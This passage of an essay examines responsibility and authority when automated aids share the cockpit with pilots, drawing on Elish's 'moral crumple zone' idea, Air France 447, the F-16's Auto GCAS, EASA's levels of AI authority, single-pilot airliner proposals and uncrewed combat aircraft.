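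Lehner and a colleague had found decades earlier that a basic understanding of an expert system greatly improved people's results. Such understanding may have had less chance to help in Bowers and colleagues' game, because several strategies scored about equally well and players did not have to spot wrong advice. The study is therefore weak evidence that preparation is useless, though it better supports the idea that different kinds of preparation lead to different habits. The researchers recommended combining a written description with structured training and time to experiment.

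Their AI teammate followed fixed rules, so a document could describe exactly what it would do. That is impossible for a language model that may do a task correctly on one run and wrongly on the next. A useful description of such a model would list how often it fails at each procedure, which AeroCopilotBench can measure. The practice flights could then focus on the procedures it fails most often, so that pilots see confidently worded wrong answers before they have to act on one in the air.

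## Responsibility and certification, 2014 to 2026

If a pilot acts on an aid's wrong answer and people die, someone has to be held responsible. Designers of electronic crewmembers mostly dealt with this by leaving the pilot in command, which works when the pilot actually makes the decision. But the aid's answer can determine the decision in practice, even when the pilot has the formal right to make it.

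Suppose the uncertain radar contact is ten seconds from missile range. The aid labels it hostile, the pilot has no other evidence, and the rules of engagement permit a shot. The pilot fires and destroys a friendly aircraft. The pilot had the authority to hold fire, but the aid had selected the sensor readings and the label. The pilot could have avoided the error only by rejecting the label without a reason.

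### The pilot, the maker or the rulebook

Traditionally, the aircraft's commander is responsible for everything. US regulations make the pilot in command directly responsible for the aircraft's operation and the final authority over it. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, notes that courts have consistently upheld this rule and that it has not changed for decades, although computers have taken over much of the flying. The rule lets everyone know before take-off who is in charge, and it always gives one person a reason to refuse bad advice. However, it does not necessarily make that person more careful. When researchers tried to make airline pilots feel accountable for checking an aid, they found no significant effect.

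Another answer is that the maker should be responsible for whatever the pilot delegates, because the maker can test the software on thousands of cases and correct it afterwards, and the pilot can do neither. Elish describes a medical case in which the maker was blamed. In the 1980s, a software error made the Therac-25 radiotherapy machine deliver a dose while indicating to the technician that it had not, so technicians repeated the dose. Six known accidents involved massive overdoses, and the manufacturer faced numerous lawsuits.

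A maker who is responsible only for the work delegated to an aid has a reason to build one that hands that work back early. According to Elish, regulators certify autopilots only for certain conditions, partly to protect against liability. If an autopilot disconnects when a sensor fails, the pilot is responsible for whatever happens next.

The remaining option is to divide responsibility by written rules, much as the Cognitive Cockpit's PACT contracts divided authority. For the radar contact, the maker could answer for whether "70% sure" is calibrated, headquarters for permitting shots at 70%, and the pilot for making whatever checks the time allowed. Even if all of them did their jobs properly, the pilot could still kill a colleague, because 30 of every 100 contacts with that label are not hostile. In that case, the person to question would be whoever decided that 70% was enough to permit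 a shot.

Written rules suit an electronic crewmember best because its tasks can move between the pilot and the machine, and because the rules also cover the people who set the thresholds. But the rules are fair only if they reflect how much a pilot can realistically check in ten seconds.

### The nearest person takes the blame

Elish argues that people who operate automated systems often take the blame for failures they only partly controlled, which protects the technology's reputation. She calls this role a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver.

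One of Elish's main examples is Air France Flight 447, an Airbus A330 that crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice had blocked the tubes that measure airspeed, so the autopilot disconnected and the flight controls switched to a mode without their usual protection against a stall. One pilot pulled the nose up, which slowed the aircraft until it stalled. The crew needed to push the nose down to recover.

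Several features of the aircraft made this harder. The two control sticks moved independently, so neither pilot could feel what the other was doing. The nose eventually rose so far that the computer classed the measurement as invalid and stopped the stall warning. When a pilot correctly lowered the nose, the measurement became valid again and the warning returned. Airbus had already recognised the icing problem and begun to replace the tubes, but not yet on this aircraft.

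The French investigators listed the feedback from the aircraft's systems, the pilots' training and the crew's actions among the causes, while American news reports focused on the pilots. Elish attributes part of this focus on the pilots to certification. Under the standards of the time, an autopilot was working correctly if it gave the pilot a specified amount of time to take over. No certificate covered how pilot and autopilot worked together, so if the autopilot had met its own requirements, only the pilots could be blamed.

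Critics could reply that the pilots did make a serious mistake. Elish accepts that they should initially have had enough knowledge and time to recover, and that it is reasonable to hold people accountable, because nobody can hold a machine to account in a way that serves justice. But she objects that "human error" usually means the operator's error and rarely the designer's.

A stronger reply is that the argument relies on a few famous accidents and on press coverage, mostly American. Elish's other main case is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, where operators shut off emergency pumps because their instruments misled them about the water level. The official inquiry emphasised the operators' failures, but it also called for better control-room design, so the designers did not escape criticism. The evidence is good on who gets blamed first but weaker on who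 eventually pays, because Elish does not examine legal liability.

A fair inquiry would ask whether the operator had the information, the time and the means to act differently. The Patriot crews of 2003 had too little time. The Air France pilots had more than four minutes, but some of their information was misleading.

### A machine that may overrule the pilot

Since 2014, F-16 fighters have carried the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), which takes control from the pilot without the pilot's approval. The Air Force Research Laboratory, Lockheed Martin and NASA developed it to prevent crashes in which a pilot flies a working aircraft into the ground after losing consciousness, becoming disoriented or fixating on something else.

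The software repeatedly calculates the path the aircraft would follow if it rolled upright and pulled up now, and compares this escape path with a stored map of the terrain. Only when the path is about to come within a set margin of the ground does the system roll the wings level, pull up and then return control to the pilot.

Suppose a fighter is banked and diving at 30 degrees and 450 knots, losing about 380 feet of height a second. A pull-up at five times the force of gravity would use about 600 feet. Rolling upright first takes a second and uses another 380 feet, and the safety margin is 100 feet. The system acts at about 1,080 feet, less than three seconds before impact. At 3,000 feet, the pilot still has five seconds to recover before the system intervenes.

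Acting so late keeps false alarms down. Air Combat Command, which runs the US Air Force's fighter units, states that the system should activate only when it has to and must then manoeuvre automatically to prevent the collision. A pilot who is repeatedly pulled out of deliberate low-level attacks would want to switch the system off, which would remove its protection.

This is also why the system cannot request the pilot's consent. If the pilot needed two seconds to hear and answer a prompt, it would have to come at about 1,840 feet. At that height it would annoy many pilots who were about to pull up anyway, and an unconscious pilot would not answer.

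The pilot can still override Auto GCAS, according to Defence Blog. In PACT's terms, the system acts unless the pilot objects. Taylor, Brown and Dickson had reserved this arrangement for pilots who knew they were disoriented, but Auto GCAS also applies it to pilots who don't know anything is wrong.

The automatic ground collision avoidance system had saved 13 pilots and 12 F-16s by late 2024, according to Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS*. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* attributes 75% of F-16 fatalities to flying into terrain and estimates that the system can prevent 98% of these. Weber (2024), in *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS*, expects it eventually to protect more than 3,200 F-35s. The developers have also built a system that prevents midair collisions and combined it with the ground system.

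These figures come from the organisations that built the system. The count of saves is still fairly convincing, because the system acts so late that few of those pilots could have recovered without it. The organisations do not report how often it activated needlessly or how many crashes it failed to prevent.

The British Aerospace test pilots of 1990 refused to accept unannounced evasive turns for three reasons, two of which are much weaker when the aid is avoiding the ground. They feared that the aid might be wrong about a missile, but the position of a mountain is far more certain. They also feared that an enemy might deceive it, but terrain is harder to fake than a radar signal. Their third reason, that a violent turn could injure the pilot, still holds but matters less when the alternative is hitting the ground.

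The success of Auto GCAS is good evidence that pilots can accept being overruled when the danger is certain and the machine waits until the last moment. It is much weaker evidence that they could accept an aid that takes over during a fight, because it would have to judge what the enemy and the pilot were trying to do.

It also shows the limits of making the commander responsible for everything. If the system fails to save an unconscious pilot, it makes little sense to hold the pilot responsible for not overriding it. The people who chose the margin and supplied the terrain map bear more responsibility.

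### Europe's levels of authority

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has included the division of authority in its plans for approving AI. Its March 2024 concept paper sorts systems that use machine learning into six levels. EASA defines authority as the ability to make decisions without the other member's approval. The "user" is the pilot, controller or other person working with the system.

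| Level | What the AI does | The user's authority | Override and monitoring | Explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1A: augmentation | Gathers or analyses information | Full | The user makes the decisions | Enough to judge the information |
| 1B: assistance | Supports a choice, such as which radio frequency to use | Full | The user accepts or rejects the suggestion | Enough to judge the suggestion |
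| 2A: cooperation | Carries out actions and some decisions under the user's direction | Full | The user can check every decision and stop every action | Feedback on what it has decided and done |
| 2B: collaboration | Makes some decisions itself and shares tasks that can change during the work | Partial | The user monitors it and can stop every action | Reasons that let the two discuss a plan |
| 3A: safeguarded automation | Decides and acts while a person oversees it | Limited, after an alert | The user can override selected decisions when safety requires it | Enough to decide whether to override |
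| 3B: unsupervised automation | Decides and acts alone | None | No user can override it | None during operation |

The level describes the most a system can do, so it stays the same throughout a flight even if the aid does less at times. It also helps determine how much evidence the maker must supply.

Level 2B is close to the electronic crewmember of the 1980s, and EASA's example is a virtual copilot. In a descent, the aid might control speed while the pilot controls attitude. They can exchange tasks in flight, but EASA does not allow both to have the same task at once. This rule is meant to prevent the old problem of a pilot and an aid both releasing the flares.

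An aid at this level has to recognise when the pilot's plan is poor, argue for a better one and accept a refusal. It should also detect hurried decisions, perhaps from stress in the pilot's voice. EASA acknowledges that current technology may not be able to meet some of its objectives.

The timing of explanations depends on the situation. For example, the aid should tell the crew before it lowers the landing gear, because this changes how the aircraft flies. In an emergency, the aid can explain later. The user should also be able to ask for more detail.

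The system must monitor whether it is still operating in the conditions it was designed for and whether its confidence is as high as expected. If conditions become unsafe for it, it must warn the user in time to act. This would guard against the absurd answers that Robert Brown warned of in 1985, provided the developers can define the design conditions and the system can detect when it has left them.

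EASA's November 2025 slides on ethics add that Level 2 systems must not create attachment or manipulate the user's behaviour. The slides do not explain how a developer should test this. The warning is relevant to aids with human-sounding voices, which in Bogg's experiments encouraged people to accept software's recommendations.

The scheme is weakest on responsibility at Level 2B, where the AI has some of the authority but the user remains accountable for the whole operation. EASA justifies this by requiring that the user can intervene in every action. That is reasonable for a slow change of route, but much less so for a decision that takes effect before the pilot can understand it. A pilot without enough time to intervene becomes what Elish calls a "moral crumple zone", taking the blame for a failure they had little control over.

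EASA left accountability at Level 3 to later guidance. In a paper for Asian and Pacific aviation authorities, EASA (2026) warned that placing a human "in the loop" is not enough. It suggested that regulators ask who remains responsible under advanced automation, but did not answer the question.

### Where the European rules stood in late 2026

EASA's concept papers are guidance, not law, but according to its AI roadmap, EASA was already applying the first two to certification projects through special conditions. Under the 2024 paper, EASA would initially keep machine learning out of software that needs the two highest levels of safety assurance, and would consider only models that stop learning before approval. This would rule out an aid that kept adapting to its pilot in service.

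EASA published its first proposed AI rules on 10 November 2025. They set general standards for systems that assist people or work with them, partly to apply the EU's AI Act to aviation. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reported in September that the public comment period had closed in March and that EASA had not yet published its responses. A second proposal will apply the standards to particular areas of aviation.

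In June 2026, EASA also released a draft of its next concept paper, which covers Level 3. EASA (2026) explained that the user of such a system might be elsewhere or absent, and took comments until 12 August. An unofficial summary, *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), describes two ways to oversee these systems. A remote person could step in after an alert, or a separate oversight system could imitate a human supervisor. With the second option, somebody would have to be responsible for the oversight system too.

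Developers still tend to give the traditional answer, that the pilot decides. Kairós Aeroespacial, whose cockpit aid was a finalist in an EASA competition in September, said of its product, "The pilot remains the decision-maker." This is a sensible design principle, but it leaves responsibility with the customer's pilot.

### Flying airliners with fewer pilots

Aircraft makers have considered two ways to reduce the crew of an airliner. The milder one keeps two pilots for take-off and landing but lets one rest during the cruise while the other flies alone. The more ambitious one puts only one pilot on board. In its single-pilot studies, NASA tried to replace the second pilot with automation and an operator on the ground.

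EASA commissioned a study of both ideas and in 2025 published conclusions on the milder one, in which one pilot flies alone during the cruise. The researchers could not show that, with existing cockpits, this would be as safe as having two pilots on duty. They were concerned about the lone pilot becoming ill, falling asleep or needing the toilet, about the loss of cross-checks, and about how quickly a resting pilot could wake up and take over. Some of these difficulties arose because no system could reliably detect when a pilot was incapacitated, which had also stopped the British "safety net" of 2002.

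Pilots' unions want to keep two pilots on the flight deck. Jason Ambrosi, president of the Air Line Pilots Association, argues in CNN's *AI is learning to fly airplanes* that an airliner's main safeguard will always be a pair of rested, properly trained pilots. The association represents more than 79,000 pilots and has an interest in protecting their jobs, but EASA's findings support its position for now. The findings do not show that airliners will always need two pilots, because they concern existing cockpits and a better cockpit might solve some of the problems EASA identified.

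Developers argue that AI could reduce pilot error and ease a pilot shortage. Boeing estimates that airlines will need more than 600,000 new pilots over the next two decades. Matthew George, chief executive of the American company Merlin Labs, says that human error still causes 80% of aviation accidents.

The percentage of accidents attributed to pilots justifies helping them, but it is a poor reason to remove them because it leaves out the accidents they prevent. Suppose pilots cause eight of ten accidents and stop 90 equipment failures from becoming accidents. Removing the pilots would eliminate eight accidents but could add 90. Whether removing them would improve safety depends on how many of those 90 failures the software would handle.

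CNN describes a 2026 test in which Merlin's system flew a Cessna Caravan, a small single-engine aircraft, through much of a normal flight while the test pilot kept his hands off the controls. The system received instructions from a mock air traffic controller and replied over the radio in a computerised voice. When the pilot said "Authorize", the aircraft began turning to a new course. It later landed in a slight crosswind.

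Merlin says it has completed hundreds of test flights and is working towards certification by the US Federal Aviation Administration. It also has a contract worth more than $100 million to eventually bring the technology to the Air Force's C-130 cargo aircraft. George says pilotless passenger flights are still far away and the company wants to put AI alongside human pilots.

The Caravan flight shows that software can combine conversation, navigation and landing, which earlier assistants handled separately or left partly to the pilot. But an alert test pilot was throughout ready to take over. To justify a smaller airline crew, a developer would have to show what happens when the only pilot is unconscious or authorises the wrong turn.

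### Uncrewed combat aircraft and human control

The US Air Force's Collaborative Combat Aircraft, which began flying in 2025, are uncrewed jets designed to accompany piloted fighters, in formations close to the mixed ones that Lizza and Rouse predicted in 1990. Software can do the flying, while a person in another aircraft or on the ground gives the orders and decides on the use of weapons. Audiences in 1987 had asked why a pilot was needed at all. For uncrewed combat aircraft the answer is different, because the person is there for judgement and authority rather than for handling the controls.

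Since 2014, governments have discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva under the UN's Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. One of the main questions is how much control a person must keep over the use of force.

A rule requiring human involvement could mean that a person must approve every shot, or only that a person can stop one. The Patriot crews of 2003 could stop a shot but did not have to approve each one, and they had too little time to intervene.
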